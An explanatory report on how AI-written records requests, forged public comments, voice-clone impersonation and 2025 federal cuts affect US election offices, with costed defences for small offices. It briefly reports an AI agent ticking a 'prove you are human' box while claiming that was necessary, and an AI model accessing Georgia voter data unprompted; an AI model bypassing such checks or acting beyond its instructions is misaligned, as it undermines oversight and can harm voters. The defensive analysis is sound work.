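A single request can take up a lot of staff time. On 30 November 2022, four activists visited the election board in rural Surry County, North Carolina, with questions about the November 2020 election, and a bipartisan team had to supervise them, according to PBS's *Public records requests create challenges for North Carolina's election system, workers* (2024). In Maricopa County, Arizona, very large requests made up about a quarter of one year's total, a county spokeswoman told Reuters in a report carried by SABC News. She said the requests were getting bigger and going further back in time.

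Most public records requests are not unduly burdensome. In the 2024 national survey of local officials, 62.3% estimated that unduly burdensome requests made up less than half of those they received, and the most common estimates were around a tenth, according to Portland State University's *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials*. Answering the remaining requests is an ordinary part of open government, so a remedy that blocked all requests would do more harm than the flood of burdensome ones.

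### What the requesters want

Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters obtained the request logs of election offices in 13 California counties and found dozens of requests from groups that dispute election results. Lost Coast Outpost republished the story as *How Election Deniers Are Using Public Records to Sow Doubt in California* (2026). True the Vote, the Texas group behind the challenge tool IV3, had written to at least Fresno, Orange, Riverside and Sacramento counties.

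True the Vote's spokesperson, Megan Denning, said the group had filed 250 such requests across the country to learn directly from officials how they were responding to an executive order on elections by President Trump. Courts had blocked key parts of the order. She argued that Americans of all political views should value openness about how governments respond to such orders. The group posts the documents it receives online. Heather Honey, whose firm Haystack sent one of the large requests to Maricopa County, told Reuters that all her requests were for her own research.

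These reasons are legitimate, but the offices object that activists have used official documents to make disproved claims look credible. CalMatters reported that some of the groups raise money from the claims. After the 2016 election, True the Vote asked donors for $1 million to verify evidence of three million illegal votes, but it never released the evidence. Earlier in 2026, the sheriff of Riverside County seized 650,000 ballots, relying on an activist group's questionable findings. People can also doctor released records, so offices should keep hashed originals.

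Ginny LaRoe of the First Amendment Coalition, a California group that defends access to records, drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In Sabalow (2026), *They made misleading election claims. Now they're targeting CA counties*, she said it would be dangerous to limit access at a time when misinformation flourishes. Refusals also hurt election offices, because a county that withholds records about its drop boxes gives people who suspect fraud another reason to suspect it and loses the chance to point to the documents. Votebeat, a news site that covers election administration, has reported that its own journalists depend on records requests, but that bad-faith requests cause understaffed counties with outdated systems, and often no way of tracking requests, to neglect other duties.

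### Why varied wording matters

Offices have coped partly because many requests were copies. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, complained of huge "copy-paste queries" that used terms her state's elections do not use. Such requests are irritating but take little work, because staff can write one answer and send it to everyone.

Suppose an office receives 20 requests in a week, and each takes two hours to answer from scratch. That volume is realistic for a larger place. The city of Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 937 requests of all kinds in 2025, or about 18 a week.

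| The week's 20 requests | Work involved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Two hours to write one answer, five minutes for each reply | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Same records, different wording | The same, plus 15 minutes to read each request and recognise it | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| Different records each time | Two hours each | 40 hours |

A language model can reword a records request 20 times in seconds, which more than doubles the work of answering it even if every version asks for the same records. The work grows much more if the versions ask for different things. One might ask for the ballot drop-box logs from the first week of October, another for the logs from a different week, and a third for the first week's logs as a spreadsheet. The office then faces 40 hours of work, a full week for one person.

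AI would also remove the mistakes that made some requests easy to answer. Oregon votes by mail, so a clerk there can answer a request about polling places in one sentence. A model that has read the state's election manual would instead request records that exist.

As with fake forms and complaints, staff can save much of the time by grouping requests for similar records. If 20 people want various parts of the drop-box logs, the office can prepare the complete logs once and send everyone the same file. If the full set takes six hours to prepare and each requester takes another 20 minutes, the week's work falls from 40 hours to under 13. Each requester still gets at least what they asked for. This works only where requests overlap, so someone trying to cause trouble could get around it by asking for 20 unrelated things.

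### What AI has done to requests and comments so far

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that AI-written records requests flooded a particular US election office before the November 2026 midterms. The possibility was already known by 2024, when *The mysterious area of AI and FOI* (Worthy, 2024) mentioned a WIRED story that chatbots could add to election workers' burden, as well as FOIA Buddy, a service that generates requests.

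Other public bodies provide better evidence. David Cuillier, a University of Florida researcher, concluded that at least 29% of the requests the federal Department of Education received in July 2026 were written partly or wholly with AI, up from almost zero before 2025. Using AI does not make a request improper, since the requester may have needed help with legal language. The 29% figure comes from Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026), which also gives the Ann Arbor count and reports a record 1.7 million federal requests in 2025.

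Much of the growth is commercial. Start-ups gather government records in bulk and use AI to turn them into sales leads for companies that sell to public bodies. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year, and NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day. Requests that have nothing to do with voting still reach election staff, because in small places the same person handles both elections and records requests. Kyle Rowe, the town clerk of Panton, Vermont, which has 660 residents, handles budgets, tax disputes and records requests. SmartProcure used to write to him about once a year but now writes every quarter, and other companies write monthly or more often.

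*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in demand for government services in 11 countries that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, but a few were organised hostile campaigns, including mass records requests and US voter challenges. How much AI contributed cannot be measured from these cases, because demand has many causes and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. In 87% of cases, AI wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

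The clearest case of deception involved public comments. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. Board items usually attract a handful of comments. A consultant had used a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. The board dropped the plan, and insiders believed the emails had influenced the decision.

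Election boards also take public comments, for example on proposed rules, so they could face the same campaign. Their best safeguard is to ask a sample of senders whether they wrote the comments, as the air agency's staff did, because a comment's weight depends on a real person holding the view. If one comment in ten is forged, a random sample of 30 will include at least one forgery about 96% of the time. Staff would need to reach the senders before the board votes, using contact details that the campaign did not supply. This takes an afternoon whether 500 comments arrive or 50,000.

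A similar check on records requests would achieve little, because officials may still have to answer a request after learning that "Mary Jones" did not write it.

### Human checks on request forms

CISA advised election offices in 2024 to check that records requests come from humans, and some agencies now screen visitors to their request portals this way. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify human visitors. They cite a 2024 experiment by Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer in which image-recognition software solved every picture puzzle set by a widely used version of Google's CAPTCHA. In July 2025 a user showed OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ticking a box that asks visitors to confirm they are human, while narrating that the step was necessary to prove it was not a bot.

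AI agents can also visit official sites that nobody told them to visit. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia voter data without a human prompt, according to Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026). Officials found no foul play.

Even a perfect test would do little in most of the 84 cases, because a real person submitted the AI-written text. A requester in California can also skip the form and email the request.

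A CAPTCHA still stops simple scripts that submit the same form thousands of times, so an office that already has one has no reason to remove it. The office should offer an alternative for people with poor sight, and should never treat a passed test as evidence that a request is sincere.

### Rules that depend on who is asking

California's SB 1159 provides that AI systems are not members of the public for purposes such as requesting records. The bill reached the governor on 28 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and is now law. It had wide support from local governments, but the Assembly committee's analysis pointed out that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so its effect was unclear. Software rarely sends requests on its own behalf. A person usually directs it, and that person keeps the right to request records.

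The committee proposed to protect people who use AI for their own requests if the "volume and frequency" fit what an ordinary person might do. True the Vote's 250 requests would probably pass that test at any one office, since each office may receive only one. The bill also let agencies use the free detection tools that California requires AI companies to provide. According to the committee, those tools cover images, audio and video, so they can't help with a plain-text request.

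The First Amendment Coalition, one of the opponents, warned that officials would have to interrogate requesters to enforce the distinction, and that an agency could avoid a request by declaring the sender an AI. It also defended automated requests, arguing that a researcher comparing all of California's counties may reasonably use software to write to each of them.

Proof of identity would help an office more than a definition, because the office could then limit how many requests each person makes. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for this reason. However, some people, such as a poll worker who suspects a supervisor of misconduct, sometimes need anonymity, and an office that accepts requests without a name can't enforce a limit on each person. Proof of personhood could in principle allow both anonymity and limits. A trusted body would check each applicant once and issue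 a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human being, without revealing who. An office could then count requests by credential. American election offices have no such system to use, and a credential for human beings would not cover companies and news organisations, which also have the right to request records.

Several states already limit heavy requesters. Illinois gives public bodies more time to answer a "recurrent requester", which can mean someone who has sent the same body seven requests in a week or 50 in a year, with exceptions for the news media and researchers. Connecticut lets an agency ask a state commission for relief from a vexatious requester, so the agency does not judge the requester's conduct itself. Washington State lets an agency refuse an automated request if it is one of several from the same requester within 24 hours and answering them would seriously disrupt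 essential work.

These rules work against a known individual who floods one office with requests, but they fail when a program signs each request with a different name, because each sender appears to have asked only once. The office would have to show that the requests came from the same source, which is harder when the wording varies.

Indiana has gone further with a new law that lets agencies charge out-of-state requesters, serve residents first and deny requests they suspect of data scraping. Adams County has also banned commercial use of its records. States may favor their residents, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a state can reserve its records law for its own citizens. Officials can check residency against an address, but they have wide discretion in deciding which requests to suspect of scraping. Transparency advocates worry that rules aimed at bulk AI requests will also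 catch journalists, researchers and immigration lawyers.

### Fees and limits on hours

A fee doesn't require agencies to judge a requester's motive, but its effect depends on when it applies and who is exempt. According to CalMatters, a California bill by Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco would let agencies charge once a search takes more than two hours, or once they have spent more than ten hours in a month on one person's requests. Journalists and educational or scientific institutions would be exempt.

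Under the bill, a person who openly sent the office all 20 two-hour requests would pass ten hours on the sixth and have to pay, while someone who sent them under 20 invented names would pay nothing, because each name would account for only two hours. A fee with a free allowance therefore places the greatest burden on people who are honest about who they are. Charging from the first minute would remove the advantage of using invented names, but it would also deter the resident with one question and no money to spare. Schmitz and colleagues found that obstacles of this sort most burden poorer people and those less comfortable with technology.

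Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that fees recover less than 5% of what agencies spend on commercial requesters. Charging companies the full cost is the easiest improvement to defend, because they make money from the records and can afford to pay. If state law permits, an office could ask requesters whether their use is commercial and penalize them for lying.

Where the law allows, an office can also set aside a fixed number of hours a week for records and release large files in instalments. A flood of requests then lengthens the queue without taking staff away from ballots in October. The delay affects everyone waiting, including a reporter who needs one document before the election. Handling the quickest requests first would limit the delay, and staff can estimate how long a search will take without knowing who made the request.

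### Answering once for everybody

In 2023, Washington State made its secretary of state responsible for handling requests for records from the statewide voter registration database, including the standard reports it produces. Yoder and Tan (2024), of the Center for Election Innovation & Research, explain that a county office that receives such a request must promptly redirect the requester and no longer has to produce the records itself. This keeps the 39 counties from duplicating one another's work and lets the state redact sensitive voter details consistently.

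The arrangement works against AI-generated requests because it does not depend on who sent a request or how it reads. The state office still has to handle every copy, but its staff know the database and can answer a second request for the same report in minutes. But the law does not cover a county's own emails, contracts or ballot logs. True the Vote wanted to know how each jurisdiction was responding to the executive order, and a state office could not have answered that from its database.

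A state can also give counties legal answers. In an advisory to counties on 10 April 2026, the California Secretary of State (2026) explained that a demand to preserve listed documents is not a records request, so counties do not have to reply to it by citing exemptions and privileges. Attached charts show how long counties must keep each kind of election material. A clerk who receives a threatening letter about preserving ballots can follow the advisory instead of paying a lawyer to work out the same answer.

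Yoder and Tan also suggest a single public database of election records, such as Hawaii's. Publishing records before anyone asks saves staff more time than any other measure. If the drop-box logs are already online, the office with 20 requests can send each person a link instead of preparing an answer. That takes 1 hour 40 minutes at five minutes a reply, or 6 hours 40 minutes if staff must first spend 15 minutes recognising each request. Some people will find the logs themselves and never send a request.

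mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* describes a British version of the same idea. The charity runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that people use to send requests and that publishes every one, so one person's question can save others from asking it. An election office could do this with its own log, posting each request alongside the records it released. Once an answer is public, an extra copy of the question adds little work, however cleverly a program has reworded it.

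The best records to post in advance are those that many people want and that contain no personal information, such as ballot logs, equipment contracts, test results and written procedures. Election offices should post them before October, when staff will be too busy. Offices should be more careful with voter data, which can be used for impersonation and for mass challenges to voters' eligibility. Emails are the hardest to handle because each new topic needs a new search, and someone must check the results for private information before release.

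AI can help offices process public records requests. Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help 'fight AI with AI'* (2026) describes proposals for software to find relevant documents and mark private details before a person checks them, and the Department of Homeland Security already uses AI to help black out text. Software can also group requests that seek the same records, which is slow when their wording varies. Someone who gets the wrong file because of a grouping error can write back, but a redaction error can permanently expose a voter's Social Security number. A person therefore needs to read every page before release, which limits how much time AI can save.

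## Federal support, drills and what to fund first

If somebody sends the same forged directive to 40 counties, even a careful clerk sees one odd email. Only someone who hears from several clerks will recognise a campaign. Until 2025 the federal government paid for people to spot such campaigns, and for tests and training that few counties could buy for themselves.

### How a warning used to travel

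The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) was the election sector's threat-sharing centre. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, ran it with federal money. Any state, local, tribal or territorial election office could join for free (McLaughlin, NPR, 2026, *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*).

The Center for Internet Security's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024) describes how the centre worked on election day that year. A warning went through roughly four steps:

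1. An election office noticed something suspicious, such as a threatening email or a burst of login attempts, and reported it. It could also raise the matter in a shared online room, which had more than 1,000 participants that day.
2. The nonprofit's analysts compared the report with others from around the country.
3. They sent members regular updates on what they had found.
4. Other offices could then block the same internet address, or recognise the same message when it arrived.

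On election day 2024, offices in several states reported emailed bomb threats, some from Russian ".ru" addresses. Police found no explosives, though some polling places closed for a time. A second wave followed on 8 and 9 November, from two of the same email providers and in nearly identical wording. A clerk who had read the first warning had good reason to doubt the second threat. AI makes it easy to vary the wording, so warnings need to include technical details about a message's origin as well as its text.

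Sharing reports can also correct false claims. Before the 2024 election, a hacker group claimed to have knocked an election website offline. The analysts asked the office concerned and learned that the site had been down for maintenance.

CISA supplied services that depended more on experts' time. Its staff ran penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system and report its weaknesses, and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated emergency. Advisers in each region helped election offices directly, and federal officials briefed states on foreign threats. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told the news site NOTUS that his state received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026 (*States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*).

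### The 2025 cuts and the money Congress restored

After President Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration cut about 1,000 jobs at CISA and $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of them for election officials, according to *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The administration ended federal funding for the EI-ISAC in March 2025.

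The administration's reasons mostly concerned speech. Trump and many Republicans in Congress argued that CISA had overreached and violated the First Amendment by tracking election misinformation. A Homeland Security spokesperson told NOTUS that the agency's growing budget under President Biden had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering". This is a serious objection to a government agency judging what citizens post, but a much weaker one to the EI-ISAC's work on election day 2024, when most reports concerned attempted network break-ins, phishing and threats of violence.

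The Center for Internet Security also runs a broader centre for state and local governments, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which began charging for membership on 23 June 2025. The nonprofit announced that it no longer supported the EI-ISAC, but two Democratic lawmakers later said the EI-ISAC still served a limited number of paying offices. Either way, a small county that used to get warnings free now has to pay for them or go without.

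In April 2026 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to continue the election security work it had funded in 2024, including the regional advisers and the EI-ISAC. The instruction was in the statement accompanying the department's budget act, and such statements normally have less legal force than the act itself. On 2 September Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee federal elections, complained that none of the money for this work had reached the EI-ISAC. Their letter, published by Padilla's office (2026), put the sum at more than $39.6 million and asked for an answer within a week. According to McLaughlin's report, the money was for several election security programmes, so the EI-ISAC would have received only part.

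On 24 September, 40 days before the midterms, CISA released a 13-page election security plan that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised for mid-August. The agency listed the services it would offer and maintained that the department had "consistently supported" its work for election officials. It also gave guidance on securing systems such as voter registration databases and voting machines (Coker, 2026, *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*). CISA did not mention any specific threat from Russia, Iran or China that year.

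Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA had not offered live exercises or penetration tests before the midterms. Maine's Shenna Bellows, a Democrat, called its communications "sporadic and irregular". But Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said some help had never stopped, including free security reviews of the state's public websites. Both accounts can be true if CISA kept up website reviews and dropped the briefings, drills and tests that need more staff. Raffensperger, a Republican, made one of the most specific complaints, so the criticism is not purely partisan.

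Relations between states and federal agencies had also worsened. In July the White House fired the two Democratic members of the Election Assistance Commission, and the Justice Department warned every state that it would prosecute officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on the rolls. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) reports that several secretaries of state saw the federal government as the biggest threat to their elections. The month after the firings, Democratic officials criticised Homeland Security leaders on a tense conference call (Nissenbaum, 2026, *I don't trust you*). Threat sharing relies on offices reporting their own problems, and officials who fear prosecution have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

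### What states could replace

States bought or built substitutes for many of the lost services. Minnesota hired private companies to run exercises and expected to spend about $250,000 on penetration tests. Georgia, Minnesota, Washington and New Mexico paid for MS-ISAC membership. West Virginia hired one of the election advisers who had left CISA.

After Iranian hackers defaced Arizona's website for candidates in 2025, the office of Adrian Fontes, the Democratic secretary of state, began helping local offices directly and sharing information with state police, intelligence agencies and other states. The office had no formal relationship with CISA, and Fontes told Johnson that the new network was "loose and often informal" and much weaker than a federal one would be.

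Informal networks also make impersonation easier, because a clerk who receives warnings by text and email from a changing set of people cannot easily recognise a false one. An attacker could pose as a neighbouring state's security team and send a link to an "urgent update". A state can avoid this by posting each warning on the login-protected page it uses for official directives, so that texts and emails need only direct clerks there.

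States can't simply buy the intelligence briefings, Steve Simon, Minnesota's Democratic secretary of state, told NOTUS. A state also can't see an attack that is still confined to another state. Geoff Hale, a former CISA election official, asked whether Virginia could still learn of an incident in New Jersey in time to block the same source.

Simon rejected the idea that states were back where they had been in 2016, and other evidence supports him. Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center wrote in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* that about a quarter of votes in 2016 were cast on systems with no paper record, whereas nearly every vote now has one. Most states also require a second proof of identity to log in to their registration databases. These improvements remain despite the cuts, although software needs updating and new staff need training.

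In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local officials said their state or local government had provided nothing extra to make up for the federal cuts. Broad majorities wanted government to provide security training, scenario exercises and help responding to incidents.

Pooling the money makes more sense than dividing it. If Congress split $39.6 million equally among some 10,000 election jurisdictions, each would get about $4,000, which would not pay for an analyst or a thorough penetration test. The full $39.6 million could support a national team whose warnings reach every jurisdiction.

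### Warnings during the 2026 midterms

Two days before the election, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials of foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence voters, but had difficulty passing the information on. In every federal election since 2018, CISA had run a war room to exchange information with states and had updated reporters every few hours. The New York Times expected the agency to be largely absent this time, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that cooperation with technology companies had also weakened.

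Election day was fairly quiet. That afternoon, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* that a bomb threat had briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place, and that equipment problems in New York and Florida had led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering. One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop-box locator. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*.

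These early reports show that some information was still flowing between offices and analysts. They can't show how quickly a warning in one state reached a county clerk in another, or how many offices had nobody to report to. The spikes in traffic are hard to interpret because an attack and a crowd of voters looking for a drop box can look alike until someone compares them with traffic elsewhere. No full public review of how warnings worked in the midterms seems to have appeared by early December, but one may still follow, since the equivalent review for 2024 came out on 10 December.

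Foreign operations could also have been active without any reports on election night. The Russia-linked video about James Talarico had appeared the day after early voting began in Texas, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asked a chatbot to check the story could have ended up more convinced that it was true.

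### The Arizona exercise

Training is one of the lost services that states can provide themselves, and Arizona had already tried AI-focused training. On 15 and 16 December 2023, Fontes's office ran a tabletop exercise in Mesa, near Phoenix, with the Brennan Center, the Elections Group (a consultancy for election offices) and the Institute for the Future (a research group that made the deepfakes for the exercise). Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties and included election officials, IT staff and police.

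The organisers divided most of them into ten teams of eight to ten people. Each team ran an invented county with a budget too small for all the protections on offer. If a team bought training against phishing, the organisers removed the phishing attack from its scenario. Another team might have bought a backup phone system and had to face the phishing. The Brennan Center's *Introduction* to the planner that followed describes three of the main attacks:

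- Emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office tried to collect county staff's logins.
- A cloned voice of a state official told offices to keep polling places open because of a court order that did not exist.
- Fake photographs on social media seemed to show an election official committing a crime.

Participants also heard synthetic voters complaining that their ballots had not arrived, and saw a fake post from Fontes's account warning that immigration officers would be near polling places. The organisers made all of this with free or cheap tools that required no special skill.

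The most memorable fake was the welcome video, in which a deepfake of Fontes wished everyone luck. The real Fontes did not tell the group it was fake until the end of the second day, and they were shocked, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024). The fake Fontes then returned to say goodbye and mentioned his son playing ice hockey on a frozen lake in Phoenix. Nobody believed this video because the script was absurd, but a real attacker would have written a more believable one.

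The welcome video is weak evidence about how staff would handle a false order, since it asked for nothing and nobody had a reason to check it. The change in behaviour during the exercise is more useful. By the second day, many participants were asking callers for credentials and confirming information in group chats they had set up with the secretary of state's office and police. This suggests that staff can quickly learn to check information through a second channel under pressure, although a group chat is one of the weaker ways to do it.

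Officials also became more suspicious than they needed to be. Dana Lewis, the recorder of Pinal County, said that by the end of the second day the lesson felt like "Trust no one". Constance Hargrove, the elections director in Pima County, recalled that she and her colleagues started to question everything. An office can't run an election that way, so training should include the short list of requests that always need a check.

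Afterwards, Hargrove told her staff to walk to her office and ask if an email didn't sound like her. Lewis removed some of her Facebook friends and began posting photographs that showed only part of her face. Her precautions make a video deepfake harder to make, but an official who speaks at public meetings can't do much to keep her voice off the internet. Fontes's office later set up an advisory committee on AI and election security, described in the Arizona Secretary of State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* (2025).

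The organisers did not publish any measurements of how staff performed before and after the drill. Participants knew it was a drill, so they were probably more alert than they would be on a normal workday. A state could measure the effect cheaply by telling counties to expect test calls before the election, then phoning each one with a plausible false request and recording how many clerks call back. Repeating the calls a few months later would show whether the habit lasts.

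### The planner built on it

Larry Norden of the Brennan Center acknowledged at the time that the organisers could not train all 50 states before the 2024 election, so they wrote a guide instead. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) turned the exercise into scenarios and seven preparatory steps, most of which require only time. It advises offices to search the main social networks regularly for accounts impersonating them, to meet the county attorney before a crisis, and to list whom to call about each kind of incident. It also says staff should be able to update the office's website and all its social media accounts in under 30 minutes. Many small offices would find that only one person at the county, or an outside contractor, can edit their website.

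The planner also includes a flood of automated calls to both the office lines and staff's own mobile phones, according to the Institute for the Future. Staff therefore can't count on their mobiles as a fallback when the main line is busy.

After the Bipartisan Policy Center's 2024 exercises, Jackson and colleagues similarly concluded that AI mostly made existing problems worse, so offices could revise their emergency plans without starting again. They saw many of the threats as communication problems and wanted technology companies and other large organisations to do more of the work.

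### How much did AI matter in 2024?

Election officials have little money, so it matters whether AI is a large threat or a small one that gets a lot of publicity. Before the 2024 vote, many commentators predicted the "first AI election", as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes. In 2025 the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that people had overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. Their case is largely about persuasion. They argue that political messages rarely change how people vote, and that voters already had more misleading material than they could read before AI made it cheaper to produce.

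The Brennan Center stressed how many uses AI had that year. Its *Democracy in the Age of AI* describes foreign adversaries using AI to create copies of news sites, for example. Simon and Altay can accept that people used the technology, because such examples can't establish that the material changed anyone's vote.

Their argument is strong on voters' choices but applies less to the work of an election office. A false message that persuades one voter in ten thousand has almost no effect on an election, but a cloned voice that persuades one clerk can close a polling place. That second kind of harm would not show up in a study of public opinion, so people have to judge it from recorded incidents. Few incidents have been recorded, but this could have three explanations other than AI posing little threat to election offices.

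Election offices may not recognise or report attacks. Suppose impostors had made 100 cloned-voice calls to election offices in 2024. If each call had a one in 20 chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be below 1%, so a lack of public reports would be good evidence against a campaign of that size. If each had only a one in 50 chance, none would have become public about 13% of the time, and the lack of reports would be much weaker evidence. Nobody knows the true chance. Reporting also seems to depend on what staff are paying attention to. Phishing usually tops the quarterly reports from Center for Internet Security members, but it made up only 6% of their reports on election day 2024. The Center's analysts thought this was probably because staff were watching their networks instead.

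Good defences may have stopped the attacks. This is plausible for break-ins, since members reported many attempts but no successful compromise of election systems in 2024. It is a weaker explanation for voice clones, because if a clerk had exposed an impostor by calling back, somebody would probably have reported it.

Attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, and events since 2024 support this explanation best. The FBI has documented a long campaign that used cloned voices to impersonate senior officials, AI-generated celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats in 2026, and AI now writes many records requests. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) uses threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors to show that foreign operations are changing their tactics. Those reports cover what the firms noticed and chose to publish, so they are better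 evidence of new methods than of how common the methods are.

Voice-cloning tools improved for two more years without a publicly known call to an election office using a cloned voice, which supports the sceptics' view. But fewer offices belonged to a shared reporting system in 2026, so the absence of known calls that year is weaker evidence than the absence in 2024.

A small office can act before the dispute over the size of the AI threat is settled. The R Street Institute's *The AI Election, From the Front Pages to the Ballot Box* argues that ordinary security assessments, training and drills should stay the priority even as AI-made falsehoods spread. Calling back works against both human and AI impersonators, and a security key keeps a stolen password from working however the thief got it. The size of the threat matters mainly when deciding whether to buy products that are useful only against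 AI, and the evidence does not yet justify a small office buying those.

### What a one-person office should do first

Time is the scarcest resource for a lone clerk, who may spend only two hours a week on elections outside election season. The ranking below starts with the measures that protect against the most serious harm per hour of work. The hours are rough estimates.

| Order | Measure | Money | Clerk's time | Reason for its place |
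|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper call-back list, and a rule for requests that always need a check | None | 3 hours | Covers false orders, data requests and payment changes by phone, text or email |
| 2 | Two security keys, one as a spare | Usually under $100 | 2 hours | Protects accounts even if the clerk believes the impostor, but covers only logins |
| 3 | A neighbouring clerk or county attorney as second person, with one practice call | None | 2 hours | Supplies the second opinion that the office lacks, but the other person may be busy |
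| 4 | Common records and procedures posted online | None | 15 hours | Saves time later, and gives voters and reporters something to check a fake against |
| 5 | A .gov address and strict email authentication | Address is free; technical help may not be | 20 hours or more | Protects voters and other offices from forged mail, but takes a lot of work at once |
| 6 | Threat-sharing membership | Annual fee | About an hour a week | Warnings help only if someone has time to read them and can act on them |
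| 7 | Private penetration test | Thousands of dollars or more | Several days | Mostly tests systems that the county or state runs |
| 8 | Software to detect deepfakes | Subscription | Time spent on false alarms | The clerk must call back anyway |

The first three take about seven hours, less time than a typical small office spends on election work in an off-season month. The call-back list comes before the security keys because an impostor can give a false order to close a polling place without logging in to anything. An office whose staff can export the whole voter roll might reasonably put the keys first. The keys work only if the state's voter database accepts them, so the clerk should ask the state before buying any.

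Posting records comes before the .gov address because a clerk can do it a little at a time. An office that gets hardly any records requests should swap the two. Offices should do both jobs in the quiet months, since changing a web address in October would confuse voters. The Brennan Center pointed out that offices can explain the change to voters using federal grants under the Help America Vote Act, the 2002 law that funds election improvements.

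The state should pay for the threat-sharing membership and the penetration test. One state analyst can read every warning, discard those about software that no county uses, and send clerks a two-line instruction. A state test of the shared voter database protects every county that logs in to it. If the state can afford only one, it should usually choose the membership, because a warning about a forged directive can reach the next county before the forgery does. A test finds only the weaknesses present when it is done.
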